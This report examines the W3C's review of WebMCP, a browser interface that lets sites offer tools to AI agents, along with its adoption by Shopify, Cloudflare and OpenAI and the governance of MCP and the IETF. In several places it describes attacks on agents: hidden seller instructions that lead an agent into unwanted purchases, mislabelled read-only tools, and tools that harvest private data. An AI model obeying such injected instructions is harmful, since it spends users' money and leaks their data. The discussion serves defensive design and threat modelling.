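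Refusing WebMCP could also hurt some of the people WebKit wants to protect. Osman cites Léonie Watson, a screen-reader user who chairs the W3C's board. Watson has described an agent that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and add them to her basket by voice. According to Osman, this is almost the only way Watson has been able to shop for clothes independently.

### Tasks that don't fit in a form

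After WebKit announced its opposition, Google's side asked whether a WebMCP with only declarative tools would be acceptable, and if not, what else would have to change. Osman reported in mid-June that both questions were still open.

Matthew Atkinson of the TAG asked a similar question on the 5 August call with WebMCP's designers. New web features usually start with a simple declarative version that covers most needs, followed by a more complex imperative one if developers need it. He asked why WebMCP was doing the reverse, when forms are more limited and therefore safer.

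Dominic Farolino of Google replied that many tasks aren't "form-shaped". For example, someone might want an agent to filter the products on a page or add an overlay in a picture editor. Sarah Drasner, also of Google, said sites such as Instacart had told the team that forms didn't suit how their applications keep track of what the user is doing.

Yoav Weiss, who was adding WebMCP to Shopify's storefronts, gave the most practical version of this argument. Shopify already had tools for browsing collections, managing orders, choosing a product variant and searching a shop's policies. He could imagine the W3C spending years defining what an "add to cart" button means, but that work would cover only one of these tools, and sites that don't sell anything would need quite different ones. He compared the demand for better HTML to asking why the web needs JavaScript at all.

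Idan Levin, whose company published the benchmark of WebMCP, doubted that the alternative was really different. He argued that if HTML could express an action's name, inputs, results and side effects, it would amount to WebMCP rebuilt inside the page. But a person could see and use whatever the HTML described, which would still be an important difference.

Farolino also cited Apple's own products against WebKit's argument. In his written comment to the TAG on 6 August, he noted that Siri's AI features operate Mac apps through App Intents, a system in which developers describe actions in code, much as they do in imperative WebMCP. This is a strong point because Mac apps are known for being accessible, so Apple had good semantics available and still wanted a separate list of actions. WebKit could reply that people choose which apps to install, whereas anyone can put up a web page.

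### What the trial figures show

In the same comment, Farolino gave the trial figures of about 172 million imperative registrations to 20,000 declarative ones, or 8,600 to one.

In the minutes of the previous day's call, Farolino mentions a couple of million declarative registrations, a hundred times the figure in his written comment, and the scribe missed the other number. The emailed copy of his comment also lacks the figures, so he seems to have added them to the web version afterwards. The written numbers are better to use because a scribe can easily mishear a number on a call. Even with two million declarative registrations, the ratio would still be 86 to one.

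Weiss's work at Shopify may explain much of the gap, since he was deploying WebMCP to "a large number of storefronts" at once. Andrew Nolan of Microsoft said on the call that the developers he talks to always ask about imperative tools and never mention declarative ones.

Jeffrey Yasskin later gave the TAG a better reason to start with JavaScript. Developers could experiment with the imperative form, and the W3C could then add the most successful patterns to HTML. People who don't use agents would wait longer to benefit, but the resulting HTML would at least describe things that sites had found useful.

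### Mozilla wants changes

Mozilla's view of WebMCP has become more favorable, though much of the evidence for this comes from Google. In June, a Mozilla reviewer proposed a "neutral" position and was willing to revisit it once there was evidence of how sites used WebMCP. By August, Farolino was telling the TAG that Mozilla agreed agents needed something beyond HTML and supported the imperative form in particular. On 9 October, he wrote that Google was working closely with Mozilla to make "the necessary API changes to gain their support".

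The Community Group's minutes show some of what Mozilla wants. On 25 June, Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla said that on sites with many pages, an agent that keeps every page's tools gives its model more and more to read, but that forgetting them all at each new page isn't good either. He also wanted a site to be able to replace the code behind a tool without changing its description, so that the model has nothing new to read. Khushal Sagar of Google supported that idea, and the group resolved to sketch an interface for it (W3C).

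Google has a good reason to listen, because with WebKit opposed, WebMCP can't become a Recommendation unless Mozilla implements it. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* page already describes WebMCP as "very unlikely" in its current form to become *Baseline*, a label for features that work in all the major browsers. Mozilla can therefore get changes to WebMCP by offering support. WebKit has given up much of its influence over the details by rejecting the whole approach.

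### A web for agents only

On 8 July, the W3C's accessibility reviewers, the Accessible Platform Architectures (APA) Working Group, considered whether the W3C should adopt WebMCP at all. In W3C's *APA Weekly Teleconference* (2026), Atkinson, a member of both APA and the TAG, proposed telling WebMCP's designers to keep information for agents out of the accessibility tree. The tree exists to represent the page to people who use assistive technology, and he expected sites to abuse it by filling ARIA with text meant for agents.

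Another reviewer, recorded as PaulG, asked whether the declarative forms would always be visible. Forms hidden from sighted users but present in the accessibility tree would clutter the page for people with screen readers. He also asked whether a site's imperative tools would do anything that its ordinary visitors couldn't. If so, people using assistive technology might not discover the extra features, or might have to turn on an agent they would rather keep off for privacy reasons.

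WebKit wants sites to label their real buttons and fields properly, and these concerns don't contradict that. But a site told to help agents through ARIA might add instructions for agents instead, and people with screen readers would have to listen to those instructions.

Atkinson also sees a lot of potential in agents. He told the TAG in June that many people with mild or moderate impairments don't think of the barriers they meet as fixable, so they never find the features that would help. An agent could offer those features without being asked. In September he complained that the specification promises collaboration between people and agents but describes something the user never sees.

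### The security and privacy groups

The Community Group requested security and privacy reviews on 25 June, with a target date of 1 August. The Security Interest Group discussed WebMCP on 7 July, and the Threat Modeling Community Group did so on 14 July. The privacy reviewers took it up in mid-July. Lola Odelola told the TAG that the privacy reviewers had "strong opinions" but had run out of time, and that they wanted a joint call with the TAG and WebMCP's designers.

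By 20 August, Onofri had shared a draft threat model (W3C). The group had agreed in Kobe nine months earlier that it needed one before deciding how consent should work, but the trial was already running when the draft came. Farolino said the security group sympathised with his view that most of the dangers come from agents in general. That helps decide who should fix them, but shops in the trial are still dealing with the same agents.

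### Which Working Group?

The charter proposal that prompted Cáceres to contact the TAG would make WebMCP a tentative deliverable of the Web Machine Learning Working Group. Kostiainen presented the proposal to the Working Group on 18 June and to the Community Group a week later. He said the move was already under way and called the lively argument about it normal and healthy.

Mozilla had no strong opinion, but VanderSloot thought it made sense for WebMCP to move beyond a Community Group. Laszlo Gombos, another participant, agreed. Farolino reported that Apple's early advice was to move out of the current group structure altogether.

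In July, Cáceres told the TAG that he would prefer a workshop lasting several days, where people could work out what an "agentic web" should be before proposing a new group in the usual way. By September, Yasskin had reported that Le Hégaret was trying to form a Working Group on how web pages communicate with browsers that have agents. If the W3C creates that group and gives it WebMCP, critics could argue about the scope from the beginning, instead of about one more item on an existing list. But forming a new group takes time, and Google doesn't have to wait for it.

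### The TAG's interim comment

The TAG was divided from the start. In June, Cáceres told colleagues that WebMCP might have the "most significant impact on web architecture I've seen". Christian Liebel liked it and thought it would feel natural to developers. Ehsan Toreini expected people to exploit WebMCP, but thought it would happen and wanted the TAG to steer it. Brian Kardell thought the architecture was backwards. He argued that a shop that wants machines to place orders can already offer them a service directly, without making them load a page meant for people.

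In July, Hadley Beeman urged the other reviewers to talk to the designers before publishing anything harsh, because surprise verdicts had led to angry blog posts in the past. This led to the August call, which Cáceres and Toreini, the two strongest critics among the reviewers, missed.

By late September, Liebel was calling the review stalled. He wanted to announce that the TAG had no consensus and list the arguments on each side. Cáceres still hoped for agreement. He warned that developers would write their descriptions to suit particular models, and that some were already putting rules in the wrong place. In an example Liebel had shown at a meetup, a field's minimum and maximum values were in the English instructions, even though HTML has attributes for them.

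On 9 October, Farolino asked the TAG to wait for Mozilla's updated position and for the W3C's next annual conference, at the end of the month in Dublin. Cáceres doubted that Mozilla's changes would materially change the TAG's advice. Another member thought an early review should come out early. Dan Clark suggested posting what they had without closing the review, and Liebel did so on 26 October.

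He began by accepting the case for WebMCP. Agents can be slow, unreliable and expensive when they have to work out a page for themselves, and tools help with this. He then listed concerns that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships":

- Sites could offer agents functions that people and screen readers can't reach. In the worst case, some sites might stop working for people at all.
- Authors may lose a reason to make their pages accessible. Some TAG members therefore want the declarative form fully worked out before the imperative one ships.
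- Success still depends on the model and on how the developer words each description. A small model may not know the language of the description, and an imperative tool can't specify a language different from the page's.
- WebMCP and the Prompt API would be the first web platform features to use JSON Schema, and the W3C has no relationship with the organisation that maintains it.
- The name implies a closer connection to MCP than really exists. Liebel asked whether there was still time to change it to something like "Tools".

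The TAG had not agreed on how much each concern mattered to the web's architecture, and Liebel said this was not its final review. Google's engineers could therefore still list the TAG's review as "pending" on a request to ship, and unlike before, that would be accurate.

The comment barely mentions the dangers that worried the privacy and security reviewers. The TAG plans to address them in a separate *finding* (a statement on an architectural question) about agents that browse the web. The finding will cover security, privacy and *identity delegation* (how someone lets an agent act in their name). A draft existed by 12 October.

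Separating the two partly accepts Farolino's argument. But if the TAG discusses hazards specific to WebMCP, such as swapped tools, only in a general statement about agents, WebMCP's designers could reasonably conclude that those hazards are someone else's responsibility.

### Dublin and Chrome 157

The Community Group had reserved 27 October in Dublin for WebMCP and the built-in AI interfaces, and Cáceres expected a separate breakout or small workshop on agents that week. It isn't clear what participants decided at those meetings, or whether Mozilla has published its new position.

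Google's plans are also uncertain. On 16 October, Chrome for Developers still listed WebMCP as an origin trial and linked only to the request to experiment. The trial was due to end with Chrome 156, and the news site Web Standards was already covering Chrome 158 in November. Unless the schedule slipped, Google has therefore had to extend the trial, let it end or release WebMCP to everyone. Three API owners would have had to approve a release, and they could have asked what the engineers had done about the TAG's five concerns.

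### What has changed in the design and the schedule

The clearest change came from a short question. On 18 May, the day Taylor approved the trial, Farolino asked the TAG where in the browser's JavaScript the list of tools should live. It was then part of `navigator`, an object that represents the browser. But the tools belong to a single page, and `navigator` can outlast the page it started with, so the browser itself would have had to reset the list. W3C TAG's *Question* (2026) records that Liebel recommended `document`, the object that represents the page, two days later. Farolino's note in Mozilla's *[wpt-sync] Sync PR 61186* shows that Google made the change and later deleted the old version. If the feature had already been fully released, that deletion would have broken every site that used the old name.

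The TAG could answer quickly because Farolino wanted help with a choice he hadn't made. In the full review, the TAG asks whether Google should put the imperative form first, a question Google's engineers have already decided. The review had produced no known change to the design by 26 October. Its request for a new name is a fair test of its influence, since renaming would be much easier than redesigning the interface. Apple had asked for more neutral names thirteen months earlier, and the proposal was still called WebMCP.

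The discussion in Kobe kept tool descriptions out of ARIA, which may prove the most valuable decision for screen reader users. The self-review and the comments on it led to fuller security and privacy sections and a promise of a hint for consequential actions. VanderSloot's suggestion led to the planned interface for updating a tool's code. Mozilla may get more changes if Google still wants Mozilla's support.

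WebKit's refusal to support WebMCP has kept it out of Safari and made Mozilla's support more valuable. Google asked what would satisfy WebKit, but there is no sign that it redesigned anything to do so. Formal objections have played no part because the W3C has not yet made a decision that anyone could object to.

None of this delayed the trial. Google requested it the day after the Community Group agreed to seek early reviews, and sites were using WebMCP throughout the summer while the reviewers met. In October the TAG postponed finishing its review to consider Mozilla's new position and the discussions in Dublin, as Farolino had asked, but Google had not promised to hold back Chrome 157 until the review was done.

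## Do they reach agent protocols made outside W3C?

The lamp shop can take orders from agents without WebMCP or any other new browser feature. It has several other routes, and the developers of browser engines don't review them:

- The shop can run an MCP server, so that an AI system can call `placeOrder` with no web page open. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* explains how to connect one to ChatGPT.
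- With an agent-to-agent protocol, the customer's agent can hand a task to an agent that the shop runs. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* page lists one called Agent2Agent (A2A), which works between agents built on different platforms.
- Shopping protocols give every shop the same set of operations, so an agent doesn't have to learn each shop's checkout. In the MCP version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an agent calls `create_checkout` to begin a purchase and `complete_checkout` to place the order.
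- AI companies make their own browsers and desktop apps, whose agents can use the shop's ordinary pages. The AI company decides what those agents may do.

The W3C has no decision to make about the first three, so nobody can file a formal objection to them there. It has a little more influence over the fourth, because AI companies' browsers also run web pages, but OpenAI's adoption of WebMCP shows that this influence is small.

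### Three companies in one month

OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare put WebMCP into live products in August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. At the time, WebMCP was still a Community Group draft that the TAG had been reviewing for about two months.

Shopify, which hosts online shops, added ten tools to every storefront built with Liquid, its language for shop designs. Merchants had nothing to install or configure, so many of them acquired an interface for agents without asking for one. Search Engine Journal couldn't tell from Shopify's documentation whether a merchant could turn off a single tool or rewrite its description.

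In August, Shopify's WebMCP tools could fill a cart and take the shopper to the checkout, but they couldn't place an order. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* now lists seventeen tools, including one that places the order after the buyer confirms it. WebMCP's reviewers had no control over that addition, because they were reviewing the interface and Shopify writes the tools. Reviewers can consider what happens when a site offers a purchase tool, but they can't stop a site from adding one later.

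Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, so it can change a page on the way to the browser. When a site's owner turns on the WebMCP preview, Cloudflare adds one line to each page to load a script that registers two sets of tools. Rowe explains in *Give any website a WebMCP interface* that one set comes from the site's own MCP server, if it has one. The script requests the server's tool list and registers a matching WebMCP tool for each entry. When an agent calls one of these tools, the request goes to the server with the visitor's existing login.

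The shop's developers may have written those tools for a different situation, where an agent has to present its own credentials. Rowe's sample script copies each tool's name, description and input schema, but not labels such as `consequentialHint`. A cautious agent would ask the user before calling an unlabelled tool, but others might not.

OpenAI supplied the agent, ChatGPT, which since 25 August has been able to call a page's WebMCP tools in the browser built into its desktop app for Mac and Windows, using whatever account the user has signed in to. Shopify says that only browsers based on Chromium support WebMCP so far, so OpenAI's is probably one of them. But Blink's API owners approve only what Chromium's own developers release, so another company that builds on the same code can turn on an experimental feature whenever it likes.

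OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes more protection than the WebMCP draft requires. An arrow in the address bar opens a list of the page's tools that shows which ones can make changes. This addresses the TAG's complaint that users can't see the tools. ChatGPT asks before it buys something, deletes data or shares personal information. It also checks before each call that the action matches the user's request. OpenAI doesn't support tools that come only from embedded content, although WebMCP allows them under some conditions.

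On the same page, OpenAI warns that site tools "may expose functionality not otherwise present on the webpage", and that this brings "novel risks" of data theft and prompt injection. Because OpenAI ships the feature, it has an incentive to agree with Farolino that the dangers come from agents in general. Its warning is therefore good evidence that WebMCP adds risks of its own.

OpenAI chose these safeguards itself and could remove them at any time. It is also hard to judge how well they work. Search Engine Journal found no figures from OpenAI or Shopify for tool calls, errors or completed purchases.

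### Who accepts changes to MCP?

Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls budgets and admits new projects, but MCP kept "full autonomy" over its technical direction.

 Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the same maintainers would go on making the decisions.

Those maintainers form a hierarchy. Under Model Context Protocol's governance rules, two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, hold their roles for life and can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the six Core Maintainers, who vote every two weeks on changes to the specification. As on the TAG, seats belong to individuals, not their employers, though the Core Maintainers include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon.

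Someone who wants to change MCP writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal. A working group normally has to sponsor it. If none does within 180 days, the Core Maintainers close the proposal, but the author can revive it later by finding a sponsor. The author also needs a working prototype. The Core Maintainers then accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments.

Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require authors to state a proposal's security implications, even if there are none. The criteria for acceptance are a prototype, a clear benefit, community support, and fit with the project's plans and principles. They don't include security, and authors don't need approval from a security reviewer, though the Core Maintainers can reject a proposal because it is dangerous. MCP also has a Security Interest Group, open to anyone, which examines threats and reports them to the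 group responsible. Its charter doesn't mention any power to block a proposal.

MCP is stricter about testing. A change to the protocol's behaviour can't become final until each of its requirements has a test or a documented reason for being exempt. These tests check whether software follows the specification, so software that correctly implements an unsafe design would pass.

MCP's maintainers have had to repair one unsafe part of its design after companies had adopted it. Traditionally, when an app needs access to someone's account on another service, its developer first registers the app with that service. MCP lets clients and servers connect without any earlier contact, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that the maintainers were working on several fixes, including a way for a client to publish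 details that identify it.

The same update describes MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display forms and dashboards inside a conversation. OpenAI had already built its own version, then worked with Anthropic on a shared one, which launched in January 2026 and soon ran in both ChatGPT and Claude. A form in a chat window serves much the same purpose as one on a web page, but Apple and Mozilla had no standards position to publish and the TAG had nothing to review.

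The foundation is a weak gate. Its Technical Committee decides what new projects must show before they can join. In February 2026, the committee had one seat for each of the eight companies in the top membership tier. By October the foundation hosted ten projects, including A2A. Its security and privacy working group only makes proposals to the board and the committee. None of these bodies approves individual MCP servers. The lamp shop's `placeOrder` tool could start a subscription without telling anyone and still comply with the MCP specification.

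### The IETF and its "Discuss"

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) sets many of the internet's technical standards, including HTTP, which browsers use to request pages. Anyone can join its working groups, which decide by "rough consensus" rather than by counting votes. A group reaches rough consensus when its chairs judge that it has dealt with the objections, even if some people still disagree.

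One current project, Web Bot Auth, would let websites check who operates a bot or agent. Right now, a program can put almost any name on its requests. Under Web Bot Auth, the operator signs requests with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the site uses to check the signature. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. Shopify already asks agent developers to sign their browser requests this way, so here too a large company is using a proposal before the standards body has finished work on it.

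An IETF working group can circulate a draft with an unfinished security section, but the IETF won't publish it as a standard in that state. Its guidelines tell authors to identify the attacks they considered, which ones the protocol prevents, and which ones it leaves to someone else and why. Under this rule, the WebMCP specification could still have left prompt injection to agent makers, but it would have had to explain why.

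When the group has finished, the IETF invites comments from everyone. Specialists from its *directorates*, panels of volunteer reviewers for areas such as security, also read the draft. Their reviews are advice, like the TAG's, but they go to people who can block the document.

Those people are the area directors, who together make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group. Each can vote "Yes", "No Objection", "Abstain" or "Discuss", which stops the document until the director is satisfied. The other directors have a procedure for overriding a "Discuss" that a colleague won't withdraw. A director is supposed to use "Discuss" for a specific fault and explain what would fix it. In Web Bot Auth, the fault might be a signature that an attacker could copy and reuse, or a design that gave each user a separate key, which sites could use to track people.

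A director isn't supposed to block a protocol just because they would have designed it differently. The TAG's complaint about Device Bound Session Credentials, that separate parts would serve future developers better, might not have qualified as grounds for a "Discuss". A "Discuss" is therefore stronger than a TAG review but covers fewer kinds of disagreement.

Even a perfect version of Web Bot Auth would not address most of the lamp shop's hazards. The shop can use the signature to identify which company runs the agent, but the signature is still valid if the agent has just obeyed a hidden instruction from a seller.

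### Who can say no?

The three bodies differ most in who can hold up a document and whether someone outside can force a decision.

| | W3C | IETF | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can hold up a proposal? | Anyone who formally objects to a W3C decision | One area director | The Core Maintainers, or one Lead Maintainer |
| When? | At the charter and as the document advances | At the charter and before publication | At sponsorship and acceptance |
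| Who looks at security? | The authors, then W3C reviewers | The authors, then the security directorate and area directors | The authors; no separate review required |
| Can an outsider force a ruling? | Yes, through a formal objection | Yes, through an appeal | The governance rules give no general right to one |
| What does a refusal stop? | The charter or the standard | The charter or the standard | The change to the specification |

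The IETF is best set up to catch a security flaw, because a specialist can find it and a named person can then refuse to proceed. MCP's Lead Maintainers have an even stronger veto, but a critic cannot make them use it. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, although both the Linux Foundation's projects company and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve those changes.

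None of the three can stop a company from releasing its own software. MCP's maintainers may come closest in practice, because some of them work for the companies that make the main AI apps. Even so, OpenAI built its own interactive apps before MCP had a standard for them.

### Did strict checks drive the work away?

MCP is not good evidence that strict checks at the W3C send work elsewhere. Anthropic released it in November 2024, nine months before the first WebMCP explainer. It didn't need a browser, so its designers had no W3C checks to avoid.

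Shopify provides a better test because it offers both MCP and WebMCP for the same checkout. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* recommends the MCP version because an agent using it can run on its developer's own server and manage the purchase from there. It tells developers to use WebMCP only if their agent is already working in the buyer's browser. This reason for preferring MCP would still apply if WebMCP were a finished standard.

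So the W3C's checks didn't push Shopify towards MCP, but the argument has some merit as a prediction. If browsers refused WebMCP, a shop could still sell to agents through its server. Reviewers who block a purchase tool in the browser shouldn't assume they have stopped agents from buying.

The server route also has gates, and some are harder to get past than the W3C's. The developers of a gifting service called Gratos had working search, cart and checkout calls, but Shopify's system blocked their software from placing the final order. They had to ask how to get permission in a public forum post, *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?* Employers can also restrict agents' connections. PPC Land reports that since August 2026, Cloudflare has let network administrators block MCP connections that avoid an approved route.

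These gates stop an agent, which a TAG review can't do. But Shopify controls access to its checkout for its own reasons and has no duty to publish a ruling or hear an appeal. A user worried about privacy has no obvious way to take part in that process.

Defenders of the browser's role reply that the browser still holds the user's logged-in session, which an outside server doesn't have. An agent using Shopify's MCP checkout has to authenticate itself or sign its requests, and often sends the buyer to the shop's own page to finish. Shopify's WebMCP tools don't accept such credentials as inputs. The page and the shopper's session determine what these tools can do, so an agent benefits from a login that the user set up for another purpose.

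This is a good reason to keep strict checks in browsers, even if other routes have weaker ones. The same reason applies to Cloudflare's bridge, where an MCP tool that no standards body has examined can use the visitor's login only after it passes through WebMCP. A browser that required confirmation for risky calls would protect the user there too.

But refusing WebMCP doesn't keep agents out of the session, since they can already click buttons while the user is signed in. The session may also be in a browser made by a company other than Apple, Google or Mozilla. ChatGPT's built-in browser keeps its logins separate from Chrome's, so anyone who signs in to the lamp shop there is relying on OpenAI's checks.

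Apple's WebKit rule for iPhones doesn't help here, because OpenAI offers its built-in browser only on Mac and Windows.

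## What should a capability have to show before it ships to agents?

WebMCP's reviewers and designers have suggested several checks that are earlier or stricter than the ones it has faced. Some appear in the TAG's public comment, and others are remarks from meetings. The five criteria used here to compare them are an editorial choice, based on what went wrong with earlier capabilities:

- Does the check come before sites depend on the capability? Blink's API owners asked for shared tests of the Prompt API only after Chrome had released it.
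- Does it bind the people who can release the capability? The TAG's verdict on First-Party Sets didn't bind Google.
- Can an outsider test whether a vendor has met the conditions? Google listed the TAG's concerns about the Prompt API as "Issues addressed" when fourteen were still open.
- Does it cover the agent as well as the page? WebMCP's self-review left many dangers to agent makers, who didn't have to answer any questions.
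- Can the vendor undo the release? Google was unwilling to switch off the Prompt API even within days of releasing it.

### A threat model before the trial

W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) is meant to help groups understand threats from the start of their work and record them in the specification. Nobody has to follow it, because it is a draft endorsed only by the Security Interest Group. According to W3C minutes, Dominic Farolino said on 14 May 2026 that WebMCP's threat model "exists in our heads". Google requested an origin trial for WebMCP the next day.

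The group could have drawn on earlier work. Onofri (2025), who leads security at the W3C, presented *Threat Modeling Agentic AI Web Browsers* the previous September. He also listed threat models for AI in the browser and for web agents among those he edits. In February, Jones asked on a W3C list whether WebMCP should extend an existing threat model for scripted AI or have its own.

A stricter rule would allow no origin trial until a threat model is public and the designers have answered questions written for agents. The deadline and these sample questions are editorial suggestions:

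- Can a site use this capability to get an agent to spend money or change an account, and who has to approve?
- Who can write the text the agent will read, including advertisers and other customers?
- What might the agent know from elsewhere that it could pass to the site?
- If the answer to any of these is "that is the agent's job", which agent makers have agreed to do it?

The main objection is that nobody can predict how people will misuse something before they use it. In December 2025, Victor Huang told the group that its security document shouldn't go into "hypothetical territory" and that the group should wait to see how adoption went (W3C minutes). Trials do show things that documents can't, such as how strongly developers prefer imperative tools. But Huang had described hostile descriptions and excessive data requests a month earlier, so the group already knew about some of the most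 serious threats.

The delay would also have been short. A draft threat model was circulating by 20 August, about three months after Google requested the trial, and people might have finished it sooner if the trial had depended on it. A threat model can still be wrong, as the Battery Status API specification was about privacy. Publishing it early lets outsiders correct it while few sites are involved.

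### Forms first, or tools that change nothing

Some TAG members want Google to work out the declarative form fully before it ships the imperative one. Matthew Atkinson told the TAG in September that the W3C's accessibility reviewers also disagreed with starting from JavaScript, mainly because they feared it would fragment the web (W3C TAG). The idea that both forms matter dates from the start of the project. When the group discussed a declarative version in September 2025, Anssi Kostiainen said that experience with Web Components, a way of building custom page elements, suggested that an imperative-only interface was "problematic" (W3C minutes).

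Google's main objection is that many tasks don't fit in a form. New HTML might help with some of them. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt have built VOIX, a framework that adds `<tool>` and `<context>` elements to a page. A site uses `<tool>` to declare an action and `<context>` to give the agent relevant information, so the agent doesn't have to read everything. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft liked the idea. But a `<tool>` element describes an action to an agent and doesn't necessarily give people a button, so it would provide only some of the benefits of an ordinary form.

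Another approach is to order tools by what they can do. In June, Atkinson asked whether the TAG could offer "a subset or a minimal part" of WebMCP for people to try safely. He didn't say which part, but read-only tools are an obvious candidate. The lamp shop could write its product search and delivery checker in JavaScript while purchases still went through a form with a "Buy" button. Shopify voluntarily set a similar limit in August, when its tools could fill a cart but not place an order.

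A browser can't verify that a "read-only" tool really changes nothing. It could try to block requests that alter data while the tool runs, but the page's other scripts run at the same time, and the browser might not be able to identify which script made a request. Lee and colleagues have shown how useful a false read-only label is to an attacker. A read-only tool can also collect information, like Huang's dress search tool, which asks whether the user is pregnant.

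A read-only-first rule would therefore do little against dishonest sites. It would still protect people from honest mistakes, such as an agent buying a lamp when its user only wanted a delivery date. It would also make some dishonesty easier to prove, because a researcher could call a tool labelled read-only and check whether it placed an order.

### A control behind every tool

Osman wants each imperative tool to correspond to a control that people can use. Under this approach, which he calls "repricing", the easiest way to write a tool should also improve the page, and a tool with no human counterpart should be awkward to write. Luke Warlow of the TAG similarly said in September that if imperative tools were based on the page's HTML, screen reader users wouldn't get something different from what others see.

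In their request for the trial, Google's engineers hoped for much the same result, with most imperative tools being "thin wrappers" around code the site already had (Chromium), whereas Osman would make this a requirement.

In one possible design, again an editorial sketch, the shop identifies its "Buy" button when it registers `placeOrder`. The browser rejects the tool if the button is missing, hidden or absent from the accessibility tree. In a stricter version, the browser presses the button instead of running separate code, so the agent and the customer trigger the same action.

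Some useful tools have no single matching control on the page. An agent in a picture editor might do in one call what takes a person forty clicks, and Farolino wants to allow tools that work in the background with no page open. Browsers could let a tool name several controls, or a page where someone could do the same job, but looser rules are harder to check. Sites could also comply with a tiny button that barely works, and Osman accepts that they will game any such minimum requirement.

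The minimum is still worth having because it makes a release easier to undo. If Google withdrew WebMCP, a shop with a working checkout would lose only its agent tools. In the TAG's worst case, people can no longer use a site in the ordinary way, so withdrawing WebMCP would cut that site off from its customers.

### Asking the user

The specification could require agents to get consent for destructive actions, as Johann Hofmann suggested. In May, Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla wanted a guarantee that a tool's request for the user's input would always reach the user. Nobody had settled this by September, when Marcos Cáceres told the TAG that the permission layer was still missing.

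WebMCP's existing function for involving the user doesn't provide such a layer, because the page shows the question and collects the answer. The group is replacing it with `requestUserInput`, but the page still handles the interaction in the first version the group agreed to specify (W3C minutes). A dishonest shop can leave the question out. If the browser enforced confirmation, the shop's code wouldn't run until the user had approved the call.

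In *Discouraging the use of permission prompts*, Marian, Serena and colleagues at Chrome told a W3C mailing list that they were discouraging designers of new capabilities from using a prompt to "make it safe™". Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* warns that asking people about every capability can overload them.

Research supports their caution. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that brain scans showed people responding less to a security warning each time they saw it again. Their response recovered after they had gone some time without seeing the warning. In another study the review describes, more than half of participants ignored browser warnings about insecure connections.

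People agree to some kinds of request far more often than others, though, perhaps because they have a usual answer for each kind. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants agreed to 93.8% of cookie requests on news sites, and only 4% of them changed their answers when the design of the request changed. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues found that notifications accounted for 74% of Chrome's permission prompts. Desktop users granted only 10% of those requests and Android users 21%.

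The most encouraging evidence comes from *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024), which combined 28 days of data from more than 100 million desktop copies of Chrome with survey responses from 25,706 users. Most respondents gave a rational reason for their decision. Respondents were also more likely to allow access when they felt the site had given them some context. That context helps users when the site is honest, but a dishonest site can also write a reassuring explanation. Huang's group has discussed a similar danger, that a site could put misleading text inside a box users trust because it belongs to the browser.

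So a browser should ask rarely and should itself write the question. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) aimed to avoid interrupting people about requests that were expected, reversible or of no concern to them. Adding a lamp to a basket is reversible, so an agent can do it without asking, but buying the lamp usually isn't reversible.

The word "expected" is a problem because someone who has told an agent to buy a lamp already expects the purchase. Huang objected in May to making such a person confirm it again, describing their attitude as "I have made my decision with the agent". But the browser has no way to check what the user told the agent, and the agent may have followed an instruction hidden in a seller's message. For purchases, a second confirmation seems justified because it doesn't depend on the model. The shop could drop its own confirmation page, which would also address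 the group's worry about asking twice.

The browser's question should show what the agent is sending, so that the user has a chance to notice a line of private email in `giftNote` or a date of birth that the shop doesn't need. If nobody answers, the purchase shouldn't go through. Chrome has already tried letting people ignore prompts. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier experiment in which a quieter notification prompt reduced the average rate of refusals by 30% and the rate of approvals by only 5%.

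The W3C's shared tests could check that a tool's code never runs before approval without dictating what a browser's interface looks like, which Hofmann doubts web standards should do. Testing whether asking for approval helps anyone would take a user study. Researchers could show people a series of orders, some altered by an attacker, and count how many of the altered ones they approved.

### What a trial should prove

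The W3C requires independent implementations before a specification can become a Recommendation. We suggest extending that rule to releases, so that no vendor turns on an agent-facing capability by default until a second engine supports it. This would fit the TAG's label on its WebMCP review, "Missing: Multi-stakeholder support".

Hobbyists could reasonably object, since Firefox added Web Serial about five years after Chrome and this rule would have kept it off by default until then. Apple and Mozilla could together block Google's releases without showing that a capability was harmful. Support in a second engine also doesn't prove that a capability is safe, since both Firefox and Chrome included the Battery Status API.

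A time limit would solve part of this problem by letting Google go ahead if rival vendors hadn't given specific objections within, say, a year. The rule is useful mainly because it makes the proponent negotiate, as Google is now doing with Mozilla. But a capability is harder to withdraw once a second engine has shipped it, so the other conditions need to be met first.

The trial should also show that the capability is useful enough to justify its risks. *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate* (Snyder, Taylor and Kanich, 2017) offers a way to compare the two. It measures a feature's benefit by how many websites would not work properly for a visitor without it, and estimates its risk from known security flaws, attacks in academic papers, and the amount of browser code used only for that feature.

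To measure benefit, two people used the same websites with different features turned off and judged whether the sites still worked. They agreed 97% of the time. After 1,684 paired tests and 500 hours of work, the researchers found that blocking 15 of 74 browser standards avoided 52% of the code paths linked to previously reported flaws, without affecting 94.7% of the websites measured. They recommended giving every site the safe and useful features by default and letting users allow the others for particular sites.

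This is good evidence that browsers give most sites more power than they need, but the method would have to change for agents. It measures risk mainly through faults in browser code, and `placeOrder` can do harm even when all the code works as designed. Sarah Drasner's comparison, with and without WebMCP, would better measure the added risk. Counting websites also undervalues features, such as Léonie Watson's shopping agent, that matter greatly to a few people.

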